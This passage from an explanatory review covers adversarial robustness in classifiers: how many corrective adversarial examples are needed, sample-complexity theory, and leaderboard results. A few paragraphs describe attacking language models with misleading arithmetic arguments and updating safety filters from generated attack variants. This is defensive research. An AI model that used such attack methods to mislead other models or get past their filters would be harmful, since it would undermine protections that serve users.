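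CLIP already had nearly everything it needed to recognise the objects. It had trained on about 25,000 image-text pairs for each photograph in the tuning set. The tuning only had to make the model rely more on features that survive an attack. Zhou and colleagues point out that this depends on how similar the new task is to CLIP's training data. If CLIP does badly on the unchanged images, they consider it "overly ambitious" to expect a few adversarial examples to teach the prompts both accuracy and robustness.

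Sixteen photographs per class yield more than sixteen corrective examples per class, because the trainer attacks the photographs again whenever the prompts change. Each pass generates another 16,000 adversarial examples. The earlier bound of one corrective example per adjustable weight doesn't apply, because the prompts pass through the frozen network before they affect the scores, which makes the scores nonlinear in the prompts.

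### Texts that people wrote to fool a classifier

Texts have no obvious perturbation ball, because changing one word can reverse the meaning. A corrective example can instead be a text that someone wrote to fool the classifier, together with its true label. Such texts are expensive to collect, so the number required matters in practice.

*Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) studied a classifier that reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "Anna sold her car in May" implies "Anna owned a car in April". In an earlier project, people had written second statements that fooled a classifier, in three rounds, each against a stronger model than the last. The first round produced 16,900 examples.

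Sinha and colleagues started with a classifier that had already trained on the whole first round. They then trained a text generator on some of the first-round texts, had it write 10,000 imitations, and trained the classifier on those. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on test texts from each round:

| Human texts used to train the generator | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
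| No generator | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| 100 | 33.0% | 27.8% | 28.9% |
| 500 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| 1,024 | 42.7% | 36.5% | 36.1% |
| 4,096 | 43.3% | 37.8% | 37.1% |
| All 16,900 | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.1% |

Training the classifier on about a thousand human texts raised its accuracy on both later rounds, which it had not trained on, but training it on 100 lowered its accuracy on all three rounds. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the gains don't generalise with fewer than 500 texts.

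However, the thousand texts trained only the generator, while the classifier was trained on all 16,900. The improvement is also small in absolute terms. With three possible labels, random guessing would be right a third of the time, and the classifier's accuracy on the later rounds rose from slightly below that to about three percentage points above it.

Surprisingly, only 39 of the 100 imitations the researchers checked from the generator had the correct label. Another generator, which used a small classifier to keep the text consistent with its intended label, got 78 out of 100 right. Using the full first round, this second generator raised accuracy to 50.1%, 43.4% and 39.9% on the three rounds.

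The researchers also tried TextFooler, a standard tool that replaces words with similar ones. It got 51 of 100 labels right, more than the simple generator, but training on its examples lowered accuracy to 24.1% on the first round and 27.9% on the second, and raised it by less than a point on the third. People attack a classifier in ways that word replacement doesn't capture.

Fairly few examples can also correct a language model's answers if the attacks resemble each other. Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, had one language model write misleading arguments for wrong sums, such as 2 + 2 = 5. They used reinforcement learning to train another model to give the right answer anyway. Training on 500, 2,000, 8,000 or 30,000 examples for the same number of steps gave about the same accuracy on new attacks of this kind. With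 the smaller sets, signs of overfitting appeared earlier in training.

Five hundred may have been enough because every example called for the same correction, which was to ignore the argument and do the sum.

Freeman and colleagues also kept the dataset at 2,000 examples and varied how many were attacks, with the rest arguing for the right answer. The exact share of attacks made little difference as long as it was above a critical level. Below that level, the model took much longer to learn to resist attacks and did worse on attacks written from different instructions. The baseline in the one-per-label experiment may have failed for the same reason.

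After seeing only a few attacks of a new type, developers can similarly update a language model's safety filter by training it on many generated variations of those attacks.

### One fragile weight

A linear example shows how one correction can protect inputs it never touched. Suppose each input has two coordinates, u₁ and u₂, and zero is a neutral value for both. Inputs labelled A usually have positive coordinates and inputs labelled B negative ones. The first coordinate differs a lot between the labels and the second only slightly, but the classifier gives the second ten times as much weight:

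A's score − B's score = u₁ + 10u₂

With ε = 0.1, an attacker can reduce the gap of any input by 0.1 × (1 + 10) = 1.1. That is enough to fool the classifier on all four of these inputs:

| Input | True label | Gap | Worst gap in the ball | Worst gap after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.02) | A | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.010 |
| (0.40, 0.01) | A | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.086 |
| (−0.35, −0.02) | B | 0.55 | −0.55 | 0.060 |
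| (−0.30, −0.04) | B | 0.70 | −0.40 | 0.058 |

Now correct only the first input, at its worst corner (0.20, −0.08). Require a gap of 0.01 there and let only the second weight, w₂, change. The condition is

0.20 − 0.08w₂ ≥ 0.01

so w₂ has to fall from 10 to 2.375. An attacker can now reduce any gap by only 0.1 × (1 + 2.375) ≈ 0.34, and all four inputs are safe, including the two with the other label. So is every other input labelled A whose first coordinate is above 0.34 and whose second is not negative, whether there are four such inputs or four million.

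The protected neighbourhood contributes almost nothing to this. The gap at the corrective example is 0.01 and changes by at most 3.375 per unit of distance, so the answer is guaranteed only within about 0.003 of the example. That neighbourhood covers 0.02% of the first input's ball and none of the other three inputs' balls.

If both weights can change, the smallest correction raises the first to about 3.63 and lowers the second to about 8.95. This also makes all four inputs safe, because their safety depends on the size of the second weight relative to the first.

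Both versions of the correction make the classifier get an unusual A at (−0.05, 0.02) wrong, even without an attack. Its gap was 0.15 before the correction, because of its second coordinate, and is −0.0025 afterward.

### Changes that fool many inputs

In this example, subtracting 0.1 from both coordinates was the worst change for every input labelled A. A single change that fools a classifier on many inputs is called a universal perturbation. In a linear classifier with two labels, the worst change depends only on the weights and the label, so if the classifier is vulnerable on many inputs, it has a universal perturbation for each label.

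In a neural network, the worst change also depends on the input, so there is no such guarantee. But in 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found universal perturbations for large image networks. Each was a single pattern, barely visible to people, that changed a network's answers on most new photographs. Sinha and colleagues also list universal perturbations among the usual attacks on text classifiers.

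If many inputs share a weakness, removing it once helps all of them. This could explain how ten corrective examples changed the answers on thousands of MNIST test images. Zhao and Kronqvist didn't test this explanation. An easy test would be to find a universal perturbation for the original network and count the images on which it still fools the network after fine-tuning. One would also have to search the fine-tuned network for a new one, because a network may have several.

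Different classifiers can also share weaknesses. Suppose another classifier trained on the same inputs has a score difference of 2u₁ + 12u₂. At the corrective example (0.20, −0.08), this difference is −0.56, so the example fools this classifier too and could be used to correct it. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such transfer occurs because networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, count transfer between independently trained networks among the main facts that a theory of adversarial examples has to explain.

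Adversarial examples don't always transfer between networks, however. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified most examples made by attacking a normally trained copy of it, so such examples would reveal few of its remaining mistakes.

### When a correction helps another input

For a neural network, we can estimate how a small correction affects another input. Suppose training takes a step of size s in the direction that raises the gap at a corrective example z fastest. To a good approximation, the gap at another input x then changes by

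s × (gradient of the gap at z) · (gradient of the gap at x)

Both gradients are with respect to the weights. Correcting z also helps x if the product is positive, makes x worse if it is negative, and has no effect on x if it is zero.

In the linear example, the gradient for an input labelled A is the input's coordinates. The dot product of the corrective example (0.20, −0.08) and the second input's worst corner (0.30, −0.09) is positive (0.067), so correcting one helps the other. The corrective example's dot product with the unusual A at (−0.05, 0.02) is negative (−0.012), so the correction made the classifier do worse on that input.

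A correction can spread only if different inputs depend on the same weights. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that inputs largely do. They took an image network with 85 million weights that had been trained normally on ImageNet, trained it adversarially on CIFAR-10, and added up the size of each weight's gradient over the attacked images. The top 5% of weights accounted for 67.7% of the total.

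Setting those weights to zero in the finished network cut its accuracy under PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Zeroing those same weights also cut accuracy on unchanged images from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they aren't a separate part of the network that only handles attacks.

The researchers repeated the selection with four attacks, including AutoAttack, and any two of the resulting sets had at least 82% of their weights in common. They then let only the selected weights change during adversarial training:

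| Weights allowed to change | Unchanged images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 81.51% | 43.71% | 40.82% |
| Top 5% | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% |
| All | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% |

Changing a random 5% of the weights instead gave 11.92% accuracy under PGD. Changing the 5% with the largest gradients on unchanged images gave 25.36%, so the weights that matter for resisting attacks are partly different from those that matter for ordinary accuracy.

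This result concerns a small number of weights, but it still took many adversarial examples: two million over 40 passes of training, and another 50,000 to choose the weights. Wang and colleagues also summed the absolute values of the gradients, so the totals don't show whether two images that depend strongly on the same weight need it to move in the same direction. If they need it to move in opposite directions, correcting one would harm the other.

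Gorton and Lewis suggest why so many inputs might share a weakness. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions must then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, an attacker who activates each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each contributes only 0.01. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so they rarely cause this problem.

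They tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one. Reducing an overlap between features helps on every input that could be attacked through them, much as shrinking the fragile weight does.

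The evidence from realistic networks is weaker. Nobody can directly set the amount of superposition in an image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured how well a second network could represent the image network's internal activity as a combination of a few features. The representation was more accurate for more robust networks, as one would expect if they had less superposition.

### Corrections that don't carry over

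A correction can remove one weakness and leave others in place. Suppose the linear example has a third coordinate, as fragile as the second and also with a weight of 10, and the first input is (0.30, 0.02, 0.02). Suppose also that the attack used for training changes only the first two coordinates. The smallest correction at the new corrective example, (0.20, −0.08, 0.02), lowers the second weight to 9.30 but raises the third to 10.18, because the third coordinate still favors the right label. The classifier now withstands the training attack, with a gap of 0.01, but an attack that changes the first and third coordinates instead succeeds, with a gap of −0.08.

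Few-shot prompt tuning can have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues trained prompts on attacked images from some classes and tested them on others. As training went on, the loss under attack stayed stable for the training classes but rose for the new ones. They believe the prompts learn patterns left by the attack on the training classes rather than generally robust features.

The paper illustrates this with two classes centred on (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3). Training favours the second coordinate because it separates the classes more widely. A classifier that adds the first coordinate to twice the second gives 7.5 at the first centre. But for new classes centred on (1.5, −3) and (−1.5, 3), where the second coordinate has the opposite meaning, it gives −4.5 at the first centre and so picks the wrong class. A classifier that used only the first coordinate would get all four centres right. To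 encourage this kind of classifier, the method trains several decoy prompts to pick up the misleading patterns and penalises the main prompt for resembling them. The paper reports better robustness on new classes than with earlier methods.

Freeman and colleagues tested their corrected language models on attacks they had written by hand. Most of the attacks became less effective, but one type of misleading argument still worked about as well as before. Small changes to the wording at the end of the question could make an attack succeed again. Too much training also harmed other abilities. After about 1,000 steps, the model became much worse at copying short sequences, which it could do before.

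Some corrections don't spread at all. Lee and colleagues did adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with and without the 5,000 hardest images. The network's accuracy on those images under attack eventually reached up to 100% when they were included in training, but was 0% when they were left out. Training on the other images didn't help, so the network had to memorise the hard ones one by one. Training on only the 10,000 hardest images gave 8.68% accuracy on attacked test images, below the 10% expected from random guessing, while training on only the 10,000 easiest gave 39.56%.

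This raises a doubt about Zhao and Kronqvist's decision to use the attacked images with the largest violations, since these may often come from unusual or mislabelled originals. The corrections still spread widely on MNIST, but less extreme examples might have worked better on CIFAR-10, where the gains were smaller.

Robustness can also weaken when the images themselves change in a way that training didn't include. When Wang and colleagues trained only the top 5% of a network's weights, its accuracy under PGD was 44.41% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images and 27.86% on test images with heavy noise, blur and similar damage. Training all the weights gave 25.21% on the damaged images.

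## How many training inputs robustness on new inputs requires

A classifier that is perfectly robust around its training inputs can still be vulnerable around new ones if it was trained on too few inputs. Estimates of how many inputs it needs range from a few dozen to a number exponential in the number of pixels, mainly because they make different assumptions about the data.

### Inputs that lie on a surface

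An image can have thousands of pixels, but real images vary in far fewer ways. Photographs of one mug might differ only in angle, distance and light, so they form a surface with a handful of dimensions inside a space with thousands. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) model the inputs with each label as a k-dimensional surface of this kind. An attacker may start from any point on a surface and move up to ε away.

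The points within the attacker's reach form a tube around the surface. A classifier that is right throughout the tube is robust on every possible new input. Local robustness guarantees correct answers only in the balls around the training inputs, which are part of the tube.

Let 2h be the smallest distance between two labels' surfaces, so that some robust classifier exists whenever ε is below h. Suppose every point on a label's surface is within distance s of a training input with that label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ask how small s must be for two kinds of learner to be robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives every input the label of the closest training input. A ball-based learner, their model of adversarial training, gives the correct label within distance h of each training input and may give any label elsewhere.

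Take a changed input x′ in the tube of label A. It is within ε of a point on A's surface, and that point is within s of a training input labelled A, so x′ is at most ε + s from such a training input. Training inputs with other labels are at least 2h − ε away. Ignoring ties, this gives two conditions:

- nearest neighbour is right if ε + s ≤ 2h − ε, so s can be as large as 2(h − ε)
- the ball-based learner is right if ε + s ≤ h, so s can be only h − ε.

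Nearest neighbour therefore tolerates gaps twice as wide. On a k-dimensional surface, halving the gaps takes about 2ᵏ times as many training inputs.

Both conditions are sufficient, but some surfaces need fewer inputs than they suggest. To show that the gap between the learners can be real, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use two flat, parallel sheets a distance of 2 apart, so h = 1. A changed input at height ε above a sheet is then at most √(ε² + s²) from a training input on that sheet, by Pythagoras. Nearest neighbour needs this to be at most 2 − ε, and the ball-based learner needs it to be at most 1. The largest workable values of s are 2√(1 − ε) and √(1 − ε²), and the ball-based learner needs about

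(4 / (1 + ε))^(k/2)

times as many training inputs, which is at least 2^(k/2).

For example, let the sheets be squares of side 20 and let ε = 0.5. If a square grid covering a sheet has spacing at most √2·s, every point on the sheet is within distance s of a grid point.

| Learner | Largest s | Grid spacing | Training inputs on both sheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2 × 10² = 200 |
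| Ball-based | 0.87 | 1.22 | 2 × 17² = 578 |

With two dimensions the difference is a factor of about three. With k = 28 and the same ε, it is about 900,000.

The ball-based learner is also a generous model of adversarial training, which usually uses balls of radius ε rather than h. With radius ε, no finite training set could guarantee robustness in straight-line distance, because a point at height exactly ε above a gap between two training inputs is more than ε from both, however narrow the gap.

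### The share of the tube inside the balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that balls around the training inputs can contain every possible unchanged input and still fill almost none of the tube. For two-dimensional sheets with total area S and n training inputs, the share of the tube's volume inside balls of radius ε is at most

2πε²n / (mS)

In the experiment, balls of radius 1 around 450 training inputs covered both sheets, which had a total area of 800. With ε = 1, those balls fill at most 0.45% of the tube when m = 784 and at most 0.12% when m = 3,072. Filling the tube around the same sheets would take at least 100,000 balls when m = 784.

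However, a network may well classify inputs outside the balls correctly. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell got more direct evidence by testing networks trained with PGD on these sheets at the centres of the grid squares, as far as possible from the training inputs. As they added input dimensions in which the data didn't vary, attacks succeeded with smaller and smaller changes. Raising the number of training inputs from 450 to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 training inputs, which made no mistakes at any ε they tried.

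Two parallel sheets suit nearest neighbour well because, if both have the same grid, its boundary runs exactly halfway between them. The MNIST results are less clear. At ε = 0.5 in the max norm, nearest neighbour kept 78% accuracy on adversarial examples made to fool the network of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy fell to 0%. An attack designed for nearest neighbour fooled nearest neighbour but not the network.

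The max norm can also make the tube easier to cover. If a flat sheet runs parallel to the coordinate axes, cubes centred on a grid with spacing 2ε fill the entire tube, whatever the value of m. Tilting the sheet removes this advantage, and there is no reason to expect the surface on which natural photographs lie to line up with individual pixels.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

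Schmidt and colleagues study a problem in which robustness requires far fewer extra training inputs. Inputs labelled +1 are noisy copies of an unknown pattern θ, and inputs labelled −1 are noisy copies of −θ. Each of θ's m coordinates is about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to a small constant times m^(1/4), so when m is large, the noise in a coordinate can be much larger than the pattern's value there.

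A single training input is enough for accuracy. If its label is +1, the input itself can serve as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input with the same label, the pattern contributes about m to the weighted sum. The largest noise term comes from multiplying the two inputs' noise together, and is typically about σ²√m. When σ = c·m^(1/4), that term is about c²m, which is small compared with m if c is small. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error rate is then at most 1%.

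The same classifier is easy to attack. Its weights are mostly noise of size σ, so changing every coordinate by ε against the weights lowers the sum by roughly εσm. The attack succeeds once ε is more than about 1/σ. Averaging n training inputs, after reversing the sign of those labelled −1, reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n and the damage to about εσm/√n. Keeping that below m takes

n ≈ ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√m

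For m = 784, the theorem still allows a single training input for ε up to about 0.05, and the √m growth applies for ε from about 0.05 to 0.25.

No learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues prove that if n is below a constant times ε²√m / log m, every learner's robust accuracy is close to the 50% achieved by guessing. With so few inputs, even the best estimate of θ has no coordinate larger than ε. Whatever the classifier, an attacker can therefore subtract that estimate from inputs labelled +1 and add it to those labelled −1. Given only the training set, inputs with either label then have the same distribution.

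Growth with √m is modest. Four times as many pixels require twice as many training inputs.

The additional inputs don't need labels. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) prove in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that in this model one labelled input and a number of unlabelled ones proportional to ε²√m are enough. The classifier built from the labelled input predicts the other labels, nearly all correctly, and the learner then averages as before. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 labelled photographs gave 32.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled ones raised this to 54.1%, close to the 55.5% obtained with the true labels.

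Even the √m can disappear for some kinds of data. Schmidt and colleagues also consider inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, each matching the label's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers still need many training inputs to be robust on this data. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one training input is enough again.

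MNIST is close to this case because most of its pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues built a fixed thresholding layer into their MNIST networks, they became robust with far fewer training images. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than robust accuracy did.

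### A problem that takes exponentially many

Prach and Lampert construct a problem in which accuracy is easy to achieve but robustness requires a very large training set. The first m − 1 coordinates of each input are 1 or −1 at random, so they specify a corner of a cube. A fixed rule, which need not follow any pattern, assigns each corner one of two labels. The last coordinate also reveals the label, but only by a small difference in value, such as 0.01 for one label and −0.01 for the other.

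Reading the sign of the last coordinate gives perfect accuracy. A robust classifier also exists. It rounds the other coordinates to the nearest corner and looks up that corner's label, so changes smaller than 1 don't affect the result. But a learner can only learn the labels of corners it has seen. If an attacker sets the last coordinate to zero, the learner has to guess the label of every other corner.

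With 60,000 training inputs, the size of MNIST, 23 coordinates are enough for this. The cube then has 2²², or about 4.2 million, corners. The training set covers at most 1.4% of them, so the average robust accuracy over all possible rules is at most 50.7%. Corrective examples don't help here, because even a million of them around each training input would make the classifier robust at the corners it has seen but give no information about the rest.

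An exponential number is also the most one can need, under fairly mild conditions. Suppose all coordinates lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust in the max norm at radius 2ε. Prach and Lampert prove that nearest neighbour then has at least 99% robust accuracy at radius ε, on average, with

37 × ⌈1/(2ε)⌉ᵐ

training inputs. The doubled radius provides spare room, much as tolerance did for Ashtiani and colleagues.

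The proof divides the input space into boxes of side 2ε. Balls of radius 2ε around inputs with different labels do not meet, so those inputs are at least 4ε apart. If a new input shares a box with a training input, the two are within 2ε of each other and therefore have the same label. An attack moves the new input by at most ε, which leaves it at most 3ε from that training input and at least 3ε from any training input with a different label. The chance that a new input falls in a box with no training input is at most the number of boxes divided by e·n, where n is the number of training inputs and e ≈ 2.718. With 37 times as many training inputs as boxes, this bound is 1/(37e), just under 1%.

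For a digit with ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 10⁵⁵⁰ training images. This is also a covering number, but the small cubes cover the whole input space rather than one ball, and each cube needs a real training image rather than a corrective example that someone can compute.

### What doubling the data does on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert measured how robustness grows with the number of real photographs in the training set. They trained networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant on subsets of CIFAR-10, making proportionally more passes over smaller subsets to keep the computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy against changes of up to 36/255 in straight-line distance. Training on all 50,000 photographs gave about 62%. More computation on the same data helped much less, with diminishing gains.

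The growth can't stay at five points forever. On MNIST, where accuracy is already high, the curve flattens towards 100%. On CIFAR-10, adding a million generated images continued the trend at first, but the gains shrank because the networks stayed the same size. Another group's network, the best of this type at the time, reached 78.1% with a million generated images and a more careful design. That group filtered its images using a model trained on 940 million other images, so it indirectly used far more than a million.

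One explanation for steady gains per doubling is that a classifier's answer on a new photograph may depend on only the few most similar training photographs. With n training photographs, the chance that the next one added becomes one of those few is proportional to 1/n. The sum of these chances grows like the logarithm of n, so each doubling adds about the same amount.

Similar photographs are hard to find. Prach and Lampert estimate that CIFAR-10 behaves as if it had about 28 dimensions, based on how the distance to the nearest training photograph shrinks as the data grows. Halving that distance would take about 268 million (2²⁸) times as much data. Getting the nearest neighbour to within a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ photographs. That is far fewer than the 3,072 dimensions of the input space would suggest, but still too many to collect.

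CIFAR-10 also contains something like the faint last coordinate. Prach and Lampert split the photographs into principal components, which are directions in the input space sorted by how much the photographs vary along them, and trained networks on some of the components only:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | Robust network, certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
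| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The 2,560 weakest components contain only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network can classify 85% of test photographs correctly from them. A small change can overwrite these components, so a robust network can't use them and does no better than guessing. The 16 strongest components are large enough to survive an attack. A robust network trained without random crops and flips could fit 97% of the training photographs with them, but it generalized poorly to new photographs. Robust classification of new photographs is possible only because of the middle components, from 17 to 512, and the cube problem has nothing like them.

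More data helps only if its labels are right. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, study classifiers that fit every training label, including a fixed share of random wrong ones. Once the training set is large enough compared with the covering number of the input region, at least a quarter of new inputs lie close enough to a wrongly labelled one to be vulnerable. For image-sized inputs, this guarantee applies only to impossibly large training sets. In practice, wrong labels do harm with only 50,000 MNIST images, and Paleka and Sanyal conclude that explaining this requires assumptions about the learner or the data.

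### Enough data in principle, too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that a shortage of data is the main problem. They list four possible reasons why known classifiers are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right method yet. They argue for the computational explanation and against the one based on data.

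They argue against the second with the bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. They extend it to continuous families of problems, such as those in which a neural network generates each label's inputs from random noise. At a slightly smaller radius, the number of training inputs then grows roughly with the generator's number of weights times its number of layers, and only logarithmically with the input dimension. That is "relatively few" compared with an exponential number, but it can still be large. A generator with ten million weights and 20 layers gives 200 million before constants and logarithmic factors.

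For the third reason, they construct a problem that about m training inputs are enough to solve robustly if computation is unlimited. The inputs look like Gaussian noise in every direction except a few hidden ones. Along the hidden directions, the two labels' inputs occupy separate regions, but each label's inputs have the same average, variance and many higher moments as the noise. One extra coordinate, zero for one label and slightly above zero for the other, makes ordinary classification easy, as the faint last coordinate does in Prach and Lampert's cube.

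Bubeck and colleagues prove that, on this problem, any learner that works from statistical queries needs exponentially many of them to become robust even to tiny changes. Such a learner learns only the approximate averages of functions it chooses over the data, as gradient descent and most other common methods do. Nearest neighbour doesn't work from statistical queries, but they expect it to need exponentially many training inputs here. They leave open whether any natural data, such as photographs, is hard in the same way.

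These results are consistent with the cube problem. With m = 23, there are about 4.2 million corners and 2 to the power of 4.2 million candidate rules, so the logarithm of the number of candidates is 4.2 million, and it grows exponentially with m. Bubeck and colleagues point out that Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem has essentially 2ᵐ candidates, so the bound for it is proportional to m. That is more than the √m that averaging achieves, but still small.

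| What the result assumes | Training inputs for robustness on new inputs |
|---|---|
| Two noisy copies of one pattern (Schmidt and colleagues) | proportional to ε²√m |
| A robust classifier among F candidates, and unlimited computation (Bubeck and colleagues) | proportional to log F |
| Flat k-dimensional sheets, nearest neighbour or balls (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell) | exponential in k |
| Any labelling of a cube's corners (Prach and Lampert) | exponential in m |

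The results differ mostly in how much can be learned from one training input about distant ones. In the Gaussian problem, every input is evidence about the same pattern, while in the cube problem, each input gives one entry of a table. The sheets problem falls between these two, but its exponential number of inputs is due to the learner rather than the data. Someone who knew that the labels lay on two parallel planes could find the boundary between them from a few inputs, whereas nearest neighbour and the ball-based learner need inputs that cover both planes.

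The condition that some candidate is robust can be hard to meet. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) study how large a ReLU network has to be to meet it. If the labels are well separated, about n × m weights, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for robustness around n training inputs. For all of MNIST that is about 47 million. Robustness on new inputs can require a number of weights exponential in m, even when a linear classifier separates the labels perfectly. If the data lies on a k-dimensional surface, a number exponential in k is enough, and in the worst case necessary. In these worst cases, no network of practical size is robust on new inputs, however much data it is trained on.

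These are worst cases, and the generated images offer some evidence about which obstacle matters on CIFAR-10. If an image generator learned only from the 50,000 training photographs, its images can't contain any information about the labels that wasn't already in those photographs. So if training on them improves robustness, ordinary adversarial training had left some of that information unused. This supports Bubeck and colleagues' view that the data may be sufficient and the learning methods inadequate. The evidence is weaker for pipelines that also use models trained on hundreds of millions of other images.

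### The best results and the data behind them

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that later lowers a result. Its best classifier for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and classifies 93.68% of unchanged photographs correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained this classifier, a very large residual network, on the 50,000 real photographs and 300 million synthetic ones, or 6,000 synthetic images for every real one.

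MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that network, at first appeared to do better, with 75.28%. An attack adapted to the added operation then lowered the figure to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives 75.28% as the CIFAR-10 record.

The highest robust accuracy Bunzel lists for ImageNet is 62.12%, at the smaller radius of ε = 4/255. The model, which also uses MeanSparse, scores 78.80% on unchanged photographs. Its robust accuracy could fall under an adapted attack, as happened with MeanSparse on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lowered the score from 44.78% to 42.25%. According to Bunzel, 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models on the leaderboard used no additional training data, so the usual training set is ImageNet's own 1.3 million or so photographs.

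| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Best robust accuracy | 73.71% | 62.12% |
| Same model, unchanged images | 93.68% | 78.80% |
| Best ordinary model, unchanged images | 99.50% | 91.00% |
| Training images | 50,000 real, 300 million synthetic | usually about 1.3 million real |

When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest models dated from 2024.

On CIFAR-10, Ghosh and colleagues got 49.2% under AutoAttack with 50,000 training images and no extra photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues set the record of 73.7% with 300 million images. The gain is 24.5 points over about 12.5 doublings of the data, or roughly two points per doubling. Bartoldson and colleagues also used a different network and training method, so the data doesn't account for all of the gain. At the same rate, 90% would take about 100 billion images.

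In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are curves that relate robust accuracy to the resources used in training. According to Prach and Lampert's summary, they forecast that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with existing methods would take an unreasonable amount of computation, much more than developers had used to train recent large language models.
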